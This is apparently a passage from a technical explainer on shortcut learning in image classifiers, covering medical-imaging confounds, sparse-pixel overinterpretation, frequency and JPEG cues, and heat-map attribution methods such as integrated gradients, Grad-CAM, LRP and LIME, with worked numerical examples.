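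$$\text{total length}=L+N\cdot D$$

Here $L$ is the length of the rule in bits, $N$ is the number of pictures, and $D$ is the average number of extra bits per picture. Suppose three rules can tell waterbirds from landbirds. The first uses the background ($L=100$, $D=0.5$), the second uses the bird ($L=1{,}100$, $D=0.1$), and the third also uses watermarks to work out where each picture came from ($L=11{,}100$, $D=0$).

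| Pictures | Background | Bird | Bird and watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **600** | 1,200 | 11,100 |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | **2,100** | 11,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,100 | 101,100 | **11,100** |

The bird rule gives the shortest description only between 2,500 and 100,000 pictures. Below that range the rule takes too long to describe, and above it the watermarks are worth learning. Marty and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, and the features their networks used changed in the predicted order. Real photographs contain many more cues, and nobody knows their description lengths, so an engineer can't use the theory to decide how many pictures to collect.

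### Hospitals, scanners and brain scans

Classifiers trained on medical images are prone to shortcuts because hospitals differ in their equipment and in how ill their patients are. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a convolutional network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. According to labels from radiologists' reports, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones showed pneumonia.

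On new X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH together, the network's AUROC for detecting pneumonia was 0.931, where guessing would give 0.5. On X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana, it was 0.815. Even the combined score of 0.931 was misleading, because the network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones. Mount Sinai had supplied over 90% of the pneumonia cases, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

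Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken, and it was right on 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai ones. It responded strongly to a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but it didn't need the token. In a sample of NIH X-rays, an average of 36 out of 49 regions per image each indicated the right hospital with at least 95% confidence.

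This shows that the information was available. Zech and colleagues also tested whether the pneumonia networks used it. They built training sets with equal numbers of patients from both hospitals and the same overall pneumonia rate, 5%, and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
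| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more that knowing the hospital helped predict pneumonia, the better the networks did on new X-rays from the same hospitals, while their scores in Indiana were lower. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so each of its figures could be off by nearly 0.1. The rise in same-hospital scores (middle column) doesn't depend on the Indiana data and is hard to explain unless the networks were using the hospital to predict pneumonia.

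Training a network for a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, a COVID-19 study, also found that the device mattered more than the institution. Its networks worked at another institution if the scanner there converted X-ray exposure into brightness in the same way, and failed if the scanner used a different type of conversion.

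A brain imaging case is less clear. In *Pfungst and Clever Hans*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 990 MRI scans of people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 of healthy people of similar age and sex, all from the widely used ADNI dataset. Researchers often use software to remove the skull from such scans before training. Networks trained on the skull-free scans were right 81.6% of the time on average, compared with 71.1% when the skull was left in.

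Tinauer and colleagues then reduced each skull-free scan to pure black and white, using three different brightness thresholds. This removed the contrast between grey and white matter, which can change in Alzheimer's disease. Networks trained on the black-and-white scans still reached between 78.1% and 81.6%, so they needed little more than the shapes. Heat maps for the skull-free scans showed the most weight at the boundary of the brain. Tinauer and colleagues concluded that the networks relied partly on the edge that the skull-removing software had cut, and called this a Clever Hans effect.

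But Alzheimer's disease also shrinks the brain, which changes its outline, and a doctor would accept shrinkage as a reason for the diagnosis. The experiment shows that the networks can classify scans without the grey-white contrast, but not whether they rely on a real sign of disease or an artefact of the skull-removing software, because both appear at the brain's edge. One way to tell would be to run a different skull-removing program on the same scans, which would change the cut but not the disease.

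### Which cues are sensible

A feature is sensible if a competent person would accept it as a reason for the label. Such a person would accept a shrunken brain as a reason to diagnose Alzheimer's disease, but not a metal token as a reason to diagnose pneumonia. It is less clear whether snow behind a wolf, the cue in a well-known experiment on telling wolves from huskies, is a sensible feature.

Suppose that 60% of wolf photographs and 20% of husky photographs show snow. Seeing snow then triples the odds that the animal is a wolf, so a person looking at a blurred photograph would be right to consider it. Geirhos and colleagues note that people recognise objects faster in their expected surroundings, though people cope much better than networks when that context is missing.

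Whether a classifier should use the snow depends on the task. The snow helps if someone wants to sort an archive with the same proportions. But if people in a snowy region want to know whether the animal in their garden is a wolf, every picture will have snow in it, and a classifier that triples the odds of a wolf each time will raise many false alarms. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder".

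In the garden, at least, the classifier makes mistakes that someone could point to. Now imagine that every photograph of a horse ever taken, including all future ones, carried a certain watermark, and that no other photograph did. A classifier that checked only for the watermark would never give a wrong label. One can still argue that something is wrong with it:

1. The label "horse" means that the picture shows a horse, so it is the animal that makes the label correct.
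2. The classifier's output depends only on the watermark. If we erased the horse, the label would stay the same, and if we erased the watermark, it would change.
3. A classifier recognises horses only if its output depends on features of the animal.
4. Therefore this classifier does not recognise horses, although all its labels are correct.

The first premise says what the label means and the second describes the classifier, so the dispute is about the third. The case of Clever Hans supports it. If every questioner had leaned forward and jerked their head at the right moment, Hans would never have made a mistake, but few people would say that he could add. The example of a supermarket till counts against it, because the till identifies a packet of rice by its barcode alone and nobody considers that a fault. The difference may be that the shop's staff make sure the barcodes match the goods,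 while nobody makes sure that watermarks match horses.

A common reply is that the dataset is at fault. The engineers asked for a rule that fits the labelled pictures, and the watermark rule fits them perfectly. Geirhos and colleagues use their example of stars and moons to make the same point: the training data don't show which of the fitting rules is intended. On this view, people who want the classifier to use the animal should supply pictures in which the animal and the watermark appear separately, editing the pictures if necessary.

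This reply is right about what caused the problem and who can fix it, but it doesn't refute the argument. Even if the dataset is to blame for the classifier's reliance on the watermark, the classifier can still fail to recognise horses. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether "wrong" means giving incorrect labels or failing to recognise horses. Someone who wanted only correct labels got them, but in practice someone who wanted a horse recogniser has more reason to worry, because no dataset can guarantee that future photographs will carry the watermark. If they all did, the watermark wouldn't be a shortcut by the definition above, since it would never fail.

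Zech and colleagues describe real cases that come close. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and tubes are visible in many of the NIH X-rays labelled with this condition. Doctors elsewhere use the same treatment, so a network that detects tubes could do well at new hospitals too. But it might miss patients who have just arrived at the emergency department and still need the diagnosis, because they don't have a tube yet.

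Portable scanners are a purer example. At Mount Sinai, staff used them for patients too unstable to be moved. If such patients have pneumonia more often at every hospital, a network that gives portable X-rays a higher score will be more accurate at all of them. Zech and colleagues warn that a model like this may generalise well and still have limited clinical use. The doctor who ordered the portable scan already knew how ill the patient was, so that part of the score gives the doctor no new information, even if the network never makes an error.

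### Confident labels from 5% of the pixels

People can see snow and chest tubes, so they can argue about them. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found that networks can also make confident decisions based on parts of an image, such as scattered pixels, that contain nothing meaningful to people. They named this overinterpretation.

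They looked for sufficient input subsets. Such a subset is a small set of pixels that keeps the network's confidence in a label above a chosen threshold when all the other pixels are masked. If $x_S$ is the picture with only the pixels in $S$ left visible, $f_c$ is the probability that the network gives to label $c$, and $\tau$ is the threshold, the condition is

$$f_c(x_S)\geq\tau$$

and no pixel in $S$ should be superfluous. Trying every possible subset would take far too long, so Carter and colleagues used a procedure called backward selection:

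1. Run the network on the whole picture and note the label it gives.
2. Mask one pixel by replacing it with the average value over all pictures. Record the network's confidence in the label, then restore the pixel. Do this for every pixel still visible.
3. Permanently mask the pixel whose removal left the confidence highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every pixel is masked, keeping a list of the order.
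5. Starting from the fully masked picture, put the pixels back in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold.

For example, a picture might have only four pixels, A to D, with a threshold of 90%. If masking A leaves the confidence at 94%, B at 97%, C at 60% and D at 91%, the procedure removes B first. If removing A next leaves 96%, more than removing C or D would, the procedure removes A. If C alone then gives 85% and D alone gives 30%, it removes D before C. Working back from the last pixel removed, C alone is below the threshold, but C and D together give 96%, so they form the sufficient subset. Because the procedure never reconsiders a removal, it can miss other sufficient subsets.

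A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, so a full run takes about 525,000 evaluations of the network. For the larger ImageNet pictures, Carter and colleagues used the gradient to rank all the pixels at once and masked them in batches.

On CIFAR-10, the pixel subsets that kept a network 99% confident contained less than 5% of the picture on average. Carter and colleagues then kept 5% of every picture, about 51 pixels, using those that backward selection removed last. They also made a version with 5% of the pixels chosen at random. The table gives the results for ResNet-18.

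| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pictures | Whole pictures | 95.2% |
| Whole pictures | Selected 5% | 94.8% |
| Whole pictures | Random 5% | 10.1% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 95.0% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 51.3% |

The network trained on whole pictures lost almost no accuracy on the selected pixels, and its average confidence rose slightly. Four people who tried to classify 100 of the selected subsets were right 19.2% of the time. Guessing would give 10%, and people get about 94% on the whole pictures. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the four people, who had no training pictures to practise on, but it shows that the subsets contain little that people recognise.

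Carter and colleagues also examined a network trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which some researchers had expected to use more meaningful features. It was also confident when given sparse subsets of pixels that look like nonsense. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of 9% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence, and these were often near the border of the picture. They were mainly on the edge of the plate and the table in a picture of a pizza, and in the sky in a picture of a traffic light.

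Two simple measures reduced the problem. Averaging the outputs of several networks led to larger sufficient subsets, and so did randomly blanking 20% of the pixels in training and testing. The blanking lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on ordinary test pictures by one percentage point, but raised its accuracy from 75% to 80% on pictures with added noise, blur and similar damage.

### Whether the choice of pixels gives away the label

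One objection to these results is that the choice of pixels can itself carry information about the label, because the network that chose them had seen the whole picture. For example, a selector might keep pixels at the top of the picture whenever it recognises a ship and at the bottom whenever it recognises a horse. A second network could then work out the label from the positions of the pixels, even if all of them were grey. There are about $10^{87}$ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, more than enough to encode one of ten labels.

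To guard against this, Carter and colleagues selected pixels to support the label that the network had predicted, not the true one, so that the selection would add no information about the true label when the network was wrong. But the network was right about 95% of the time, so its prediction usually reveals the true label. The network trained on the selected pixels reached 95.0% accuracy, about the same as the network that selected them, as one would expect if it had learned to infer that network's prediction from the selection.

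The random subsets are a better control, because their positions contain no information about the label. A network trained on them reached 51%, so 51 scattered pixels contain a good deal of information about the class, perhaps through colours such as the blue behind ships and aeroplanes. The selection accounts for the other 44 points. It may have found the most informative pixels or encoded the label in their positions, and this control can't distinguish the two.

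Tests on other networks don't rule out a leak either. A second ResNet-18, trained on whole pictures from a different random start, classified only 25.8% of the first one's subsets correctly, and two other architectures got 29.2% and 27.5%. Yet new networks of all three architectures did well after training on the subsets. Carter and colleagues take this as evidence that the subsets contain real patterns in the data, which different networks can learn. But a leak would produce the same results, because networks that had never seen the selector's choices would do badly on the subsets, and networks trained on them would learn to decode those choices.

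A stricter test would be to pick a class at random for each picture and select the pixels that best support that class. If a new network could learn these random classes from the selected pixels, then pixel selection can encode a class that the picture doesn't show.

The objection doesn't affect the finding that the original network was highly confident when it was given only a few pixels that mean nothing to people. That finding holds however the pixels were chosen, although masked pictures are also unlike the network's training pictures. But it doesn't show that the network relied on those pixels when it labelled the whole picture. Other sets of pixels may also have been enough, just as either the mane or the legs could be enough for the label "horse". Carter and colleagues' two selection procedures found different sufficient subsets for the same kind of picture.

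### Frequency shortcuts

A cue can also be spread over the whole picture. Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different widths and directions, and a calculation called the Fourier transform gives the strength of each. Broad waves, called low frequencies, make up gradual changes such as shading, while narrow waves, called high frequencies, make up fine detail. Researchers can filter a picture by deleting some of the waves and adding up the rest.

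Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, looked for frequencies that are enough to recognise a particular class. They deleted one frequency at a time from all pictures of the class, measured how much the loss rose, and then kept only the 5% of frequencies that mattered most. In a test with ten ImageNet classes, ResNet-18 still recognised 80% of the zebras after this filtering, compared with 96% in the original pictures, but none of the wagons. The network also labelled a picture of zebra-patterned clothes "zebra" with 99.84% confidence.

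As a check, the experimenters then applied each class's filter to pictures of the other classes. The zebra filter made ResNet-18 classify 12% of the other pictures as zebras. With the Siamese cat filter, a network trained on repainted pictures correctly classified 98% of the Siamese cats, but it also classified 55% of the other pictures as Siamese cats. The filter had evidently given all the pictures something that the network associated with Siamese cats. This resembles the problem with selected pixels, because the experimenters chose the filter to suit the label.

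The method would have taken about a year of computing to cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, cut this to nine days by testing random groups of frequencies and searching only within the best ones. In their most extreme case, ResNet-18 recognised 66% of window screens in the original pictures and 94% when the pictures kept only about 5% of their frequencies. They classified shortcuts by this recognition rate alone, so part of the 94% may come from a filter that makes almost anything look like a mesh.

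Networks were generally more accurate on the classes with frequency shortcuts than on the others, both on ordinary photographs and on versions with noise or blur. They were less accurate on those classes when tested on paintings, cartoons and toys, which change or remove the usual textures. By the definition of Geirhos and colleagues, the cues are therefore shortcuts when the task is to recognise cartoons, though they may just be useful features if the network is only used on photographs.

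A cue of this kind can even lower accuracy on pictures from the same source as the training data. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which fine texture matters more than an object's outline, such as classifying tissue samples and fabrics. Networks trained on the original images depended mostly on a few of the lowest frequencies, which contain shading and camera effects. When Şirin and colleagues removed these frequencies from both the training and the test images, accuracy rose by up to 10%. On CIFAR-10, where shape matters more, it rose by only 0.6%.

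The original networks had therefore not learned better features that were in their training data, which fits the idea that a feature's availability can outweigh its predictivity. Şirin and colleagues report a larger gain, up to 40%, on images with artificial fog. But fog consists mainly of low frequencies, and in this test they deleted those frequencies after adding the fog, so some of the gain must come from removing the fog itself.

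### Traces of the camera

Cameras and image software leave faint traces in pictures. The JPEG format, for example, saves space by discarding detail, and the quality setting affects what it discards. Earlier work had shown that such traces can affect the output of vision encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) investigated where this sensitivity comes from.

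Traces of how an image was taken or compressed are linked to the labels in some common datasets. In a collection of captioned web images, pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, presumably because photographers stand far from the players. In ImageNet, JPEG settings are linked to the classes, but very weakly. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association), the link was 0.047 in the standard version and 0.067 in a larger version with more classes. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to the traces, though the two groups of networks also differed slightly in how they were trained.

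To test the cause directly, Stojnić and colleagues gave each ImageNet class its own JPEG setting and recompressed the training pictures. In one version, every picture got its class's setting. In others, only a certain share did, and the rest got random settings. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version and measured its sensitivity in two ways.

The first measure was how well a probe could read the JPEG setting from the network's activations. The second was how much the network's accuracy changed when the experimenters changed the JPEG settings of reference pictures. They labelled each test picture by finding the reference pictures most similar to it in the network's activations. In one run, the reference pictures of the correct class had the same JPEG setting as the test picture and all the others had a different one. In another run, this was reversed. A network that ignored compression would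 be equally accurate in both runs, so the difference in accuracy measures how much compression affects the label.

Both measures rose as the link between class and JPEG setting became stronger. When the link was complete, the activations for two example classes grouped the pictures by compression, with the classes almost completely mixed. The networks also became more sensitive to traces that nobody had linked to the classes, such as those left by resizing or by the camera's make. They seem to have learned to use faint pixel-level traces in general.

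The network trained on ordinary ImageNet was only mildly affected. Its early layers contained clear information about compression, but its deeper layers contained less, so it had largely learned to discard the traces. The strong effects came from links that the experimenters had added. The natural links are stronger in captioned web images. Stojnić and colleagues varied them by choosing which pictures to include, and the networks trained on the more strongly linked selection were again more sensitive.

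Sensitivity to such traces can help a network tell AI-generated pictures from real photographs, which depends on faint pixel-level differences. The networks trained with strong JPEG links were better at this task. The same sensitivity is usually a drawback for recognising objects. Blurring some training pictures, removing their colour or changing it at random made a ResNet-50 less sensitive. Its accuracy rose from 34.5% to 37.7% on paintings, cartoons and similar images, and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. Those changes also make colour and fine texture less reliable cues during training, so the improvement may not be due only to reduced sensitivity to camera traces.

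## Heat maps that score the pixels of one image

In most of the tests described so far, researchers changed a feature they suspected mattered, such as the background, the hospital or the JPEG setting, and recorded what happened to the labels. A heat map, also called a saliency map or an attribution, can be made without such a guess. It takes one image and one class and gives every pixel or region a score for its part in the output, usually shown as colours laid over the image. The methods differ in what they count as a pixel's part in the output, so interpreting the colours requires knowing what the method calculates. Researchers need separate tests to determine whether the maps match what a network computes and whether they expose shortcuts.

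### The plain gradient

The simplest map shows which pixels would change the class score most if their values changed slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it from the input gradient. Each pixel $j$ has three derivatives of the class score $s_c$, one for each colour channel $r$, and its own score is the largest of them, ignoring the sign:

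$$M_j=\max_{r}\left|\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial x_{j,r}}\right|$$

If the derivatives at a pixel are 0.002, −0.005 and 0.001, its score is 0.005. Computing the whole map takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Because the formula drops the signs, the map doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the class score.

Simonyan and colleagues expected the highest scores to fall on the object, and they used the maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. That was respectable for a network trained on labels without object positions.

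The gradient can miss a feature that matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with one input as an example. It uses ReLU, the standard name for the step that sets negative numbers to zero:

$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$$

The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays at 1, which is called saturation. At $x=2$ the derivative is 0, so a gradient map gives the input a score of 0, even though removing the input would lower the output to 0. The derivative is correct, but it measures only the effect of small changes. Similarly, if a horse's mane is twice as distinct as it has to be for the network to recognize the horse, slightly blurring it may change nothing, but erasing it may change the label.

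Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, adds a second kind of saturation. The derivative of a class's probability with respect to its own score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.13 when the network is 84.4% confident and 0.0001 when it is 99.99% confident. A gradient map of the probability therefore fades as confidence grows. Simonyan and colleagues used the scores before softmax, which avoids this problem but not saturation inside the network.

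### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a method that also covers large changes. Integrated gradients compares the image $x$ with a baseline image $x'$, often a black one, and measures how much each pixel contributed to the difference between the two outputs:

$$IG_j=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

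In practice a computer replaces the integral with an average:

1. Choose a baseline image.
2. Make a series of blends that go from the baseline to the image in equal steps.
3. Compute the gradient for each blend and average the gradients.
4. Multiply each pixel's average by the difference between its value in the image and in the baseline.

For the function above, with baseline 0 and $x=2$, the blends run from 0 to 2. The derivative is 1 over the first half of that range and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.5. The score is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the full rise in the output. With 25 steps, 12 of the blends fall below 1, so the score is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right value.

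The right value is known because of a property they call completeness. The scores of all the pixels always add up to the difference between the two outputs:

$$\sum_j IG_j=f(x)-f(x')$$

If the network gives the image a 90% probability of "horse" and the baseline 0%, the scores add up to 0.9. A user can check this sum, and can add up the scores in a region to get its share. Completeness doesn't determine how to divide the total among the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for their division from further axioms, such as that a pixel the function ignores must get zero. They claimed that only their method satisfies the axioms, but other researchers later found counterexamples. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) supported the claim with four different sets of axioms, each of which singles out integrated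 gradients within a class of methods.

The scores still depend on the baseline. The formula multiplies by $x_j-x'_j$, so a pixel with the same value in the image and the baseline scores exactly zero, whatever the network does with it. Suppose the picture of a dark horse against a pale sky has only two pixels, a horse pixel with value 0 (black) and a sky pixel with value 1 (white), and the network's score is the contrast between them, sky minus horse, which is 1.

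| Baseline | Output for the baseline | Horse pixel | Sky pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All the credit goes to the sky with the black baseline and to the horse with the white one. Both maps satisfy completeness, and both baselines show no contrast, so neither choice is an obvious mistake. Someone who saw only the map from the black baseline might conclude that the network doesn't rely on horses.

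Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with no signal and a score near zero. They note that random noise fits this description as well as black does, although black may give cleaner pictures of edges. They used a black baseline to score the pixels of retinal photographs for a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The scores were positive around the edges of the lesions and negative inside them, from which the researchers concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. Since each score depends on how far a pixel is from black, one would want to see the same pattern with another baseline before relying on it.

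### Grad-CAM and the evidence it drops

Maps of single pixels often look like scattered dots. Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, works with the feature maps of a late convolutional layer instead. It shows the areas in which the feature maps that favour a class responded strongly. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first give each feature map $A^k$ a weight, which is the average derivative of the class score over the map's $Z$ positions:

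$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

They then multiply each map by its weight, add the results and set negative totals to zero:

$$L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Big)$$

Suppose the class is "horse" and the layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 positions. The first responds to hooves and the second to antlers:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

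If the derivatives for the first map are 0.5, 1.5, 1 and 1, its weight is 1. If those for the second are −2, −0.5, −1 and −0.5, its weight is −1, because antlers count against a horse. The weighted sum and the final map are

$$A^1-A^2=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\1&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Both positions on the right contained evidence against "horse", but the final map shows them as 0, the same value it would give an empty patch of sky. Selvaraju and colleagues dropped negative values because these probably belong to other objects in the picture, and including them made the right object harder to locate. They offer a second map that reverses the signs of the derivatives. In this example it would be 0 on the left and 2 at both positions on the right, marking areas whose removal should make the network more confident of a horse.

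Averaging the derivatives loses information too. At the top right, multiplying each response by its own derivative gives 1 × 1.5 − 3 × 0.5 = 0, so the evidence there is balanced, but the averaged weights gave −2. This mismatch can occur in networks with more layers after the feature maps, but not in a network that averages its last feature maps and feeds the averages straight into the class scores, because every position in a map then has the same derivative. Grad-CAM's heat maps are also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used most, the last feature maps had 14 by 14 positions, so each position covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide.

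"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" describes a network trained on pictures from a search engine to tell doctors from nurses. The network was right on 82% of new pictures. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and in the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Accuracy rose to 90% after female doctors and male nurses were added to the training pictures, with the number of pictures kept the same. The improvement supports the interpretation that the network had relied on gender, although counting the men and women in the training pictures would have suggested the same fix.

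A map can look convincing for a class that the network has rejected. Selvaraju and colleagues added an adversarial perturbation to a photograph of a dog and a cat, so that the network labelled it "airliner" with over 99.99% confidence and gave "boxer", the dog's correct breed, a probability of about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They took this as a sign of the method's robustness, but it also means that a well-placed map for a class is not evidence that the network favours it. Programs usually rescale the colours for display, so strong and weak evidence can look alike.

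### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which dates from 2015, divides the class score among the pixels. It works backwards from the output, dividing each unit's share of the score, called its relevance, among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, therefore characterise LRP by its conservation rule, which determines what passes from layer to layer.

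The epsilon rule is one common version. Let $a_j$ be the activation of unit $j$, $w_{jk}$ the weight connecting it to unit $k$ in the next layer, and $z_k$ the sum that unit $k$ receives. If $R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$, then unit $j$ gets

$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_jw_{jk}}{z_k+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\,R_k,\qquad z_k=\sum_ja_jw_{jk}$$

The small positive number $\varepsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero. For example, a layer might have two inputs, $a_1=2$ and $a_2=1$, and two units, A and B. Unit A has weights 1 and 2, so it receives 2 + 2 = 4. Unit B has weights 2 and −3, so it receives 4 − 3 = 1. If the class score is A plus twice B, then A contributes 4 and B contributes 2, for a total of 6.

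| | From A | From B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$, with $\varepsilon=0$ | 2/4 × 4 = 2 | 4/1 × 2 = 8 | 10 |
| $a_2$, with $\varepsilon=0$ | 2/4 × 4 = 2 | −3/1 × 2 = −6 | −4 |
| $a_1$, with $\varepsilon=1$ | 2/5 × 4 = 1.6 | 4/2 × 2 = 4 | 5.6 |
| $a_2$, with $\varepsilon=1$ | 2/5 × 4 = 1.6 | −3/2 × 2 = −3 | −1.4 |

Without $\varepsilon$, the relevances add up to the class score, 10 − 4 = 6. But the inputs to unit B nearly cancel, so it produces scores several times larger than its own relevance. With $\varepsilon=1$, a large value that makes the effect easy to see, the scores are less extreme but add up to only 4.2, so 1.8 of the class score is lost. To get a heat map, a computer repeats the step for every layer down to the pixels.

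Multiplying each input by its derivative, which is 5 for $a_1$ and −4 for $a_2$, also gives the scores of 10 and −4. Sarpong and Commey list as a general result that LRP with a negligible $\varepsilon$ gives the same scores as the gradient times the input in ReLU networks without added constants.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores to two networks that always produce the same output. Their example has two inputs:

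$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$
$$g=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The two networks differ only in where they subtract the 1. At $x_1=3$ and $x_2=1$, both outputs are 1. If units divide their relevance among their inputs and give none to the constant, the contributions of 3 and −1 in $f$ produce scores of 1.5 and −0.5, while the contributions of 2 and −1 in $g$ produce scores of 2 and −1. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. Giving the constant its own share of relevance removes the disagreement in this example, since the scores are then 3 and −1 in both networks. LRP users therefore have to state how they treated the constants as well as which rule they used.

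### Covering parts of the picture

The remaining methods need no access to a network's layers. They change the image and record what the model does. Occlusion, the most direct, measures how much the probability of a class drops when someone covers one region $r$:

$$O_r=p_c(x)-p_c(x\text{ with }r\text{ covered})$$

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over pictures to test whether a network was recognising the object or using its surroundings. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the label changed to "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the most active feature map responded to the lettering, but the label depended most on a wheel, so the strongest response inside the network did not show what mattered most to the output.

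Occlusion is slow because the classifier has to run once for each position of the square. Moving a 32-pixel square in steps of 8 pixels across a 224-by-224-pixel image takes 625 runs. The result also depends on the square's size and colour. Because the method covers only one place at a time, it can miss redundant features such as the mane and the legs.

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, covers many regions at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to find a simple formula that imitates the classifier on altered versions of one picture:

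1. Divide the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the class.
4. Fit a weighted sum that predicts this probability from which patches are visible, counting the copies most like the original more heavily.

If $z_j$ is 1 when patch $j$ is visible and 0 when it is grey, the weighted sum is $g(z)=w_0+\sum_jw_jz_j$. LIME chooses the weights to minimise

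$$\sum_z e^{-D(x,x_z)^2/\sigma^2}\big(f(x_z)-g(z)\big)^2$$

Here $x_z$ is the altered copy, $D$ is its distance from the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance. To keep the explanation short, LIME allows only a few patches, for example ten, to have nonzero weights, and the weights form the heat map.

Suppose a picture has two patches, an animal and some snow. The probability of "wolf" is 90% with both visible, 80% with only the snow, 20% with only the animal and 10% with neither. The formula 10 + 70 × snow + 10 × animal, where each variable is 1 if the patch is visible and 0 if it is covered, fits all four numbers, so the snow gets 70 points and the animal 10. Occlusion gives the same scores, because covering the snow lowers the probability from 90% to 20% and covering the animal lowers it to 80%.

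A weighted sum rarely fits a real classifier so well, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how good the fit is. Some behaviour also can't be explained by any method that greys out patches. Their example is a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone belongs to the whole image rather than to particular patches. Speed was another drawback in 2016, when explaining one label from a large network took about ten minutes.

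### The wolf and husky experiment

To test whether LIME's maps help people notice a bad classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained one. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then trained a simple classifier on features of these photographs taken from an early layer of Inception, an ImageNet network. On 60 other pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

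The 27 participants were graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten pictures with the classifier's labels and no explanations. Eight labels were right. The two errors were a wolf without snow, labelled "husky", and a husky on snow, labelled "wolf". The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again. Three other people read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had identified the snow or background as a possible cue.

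| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

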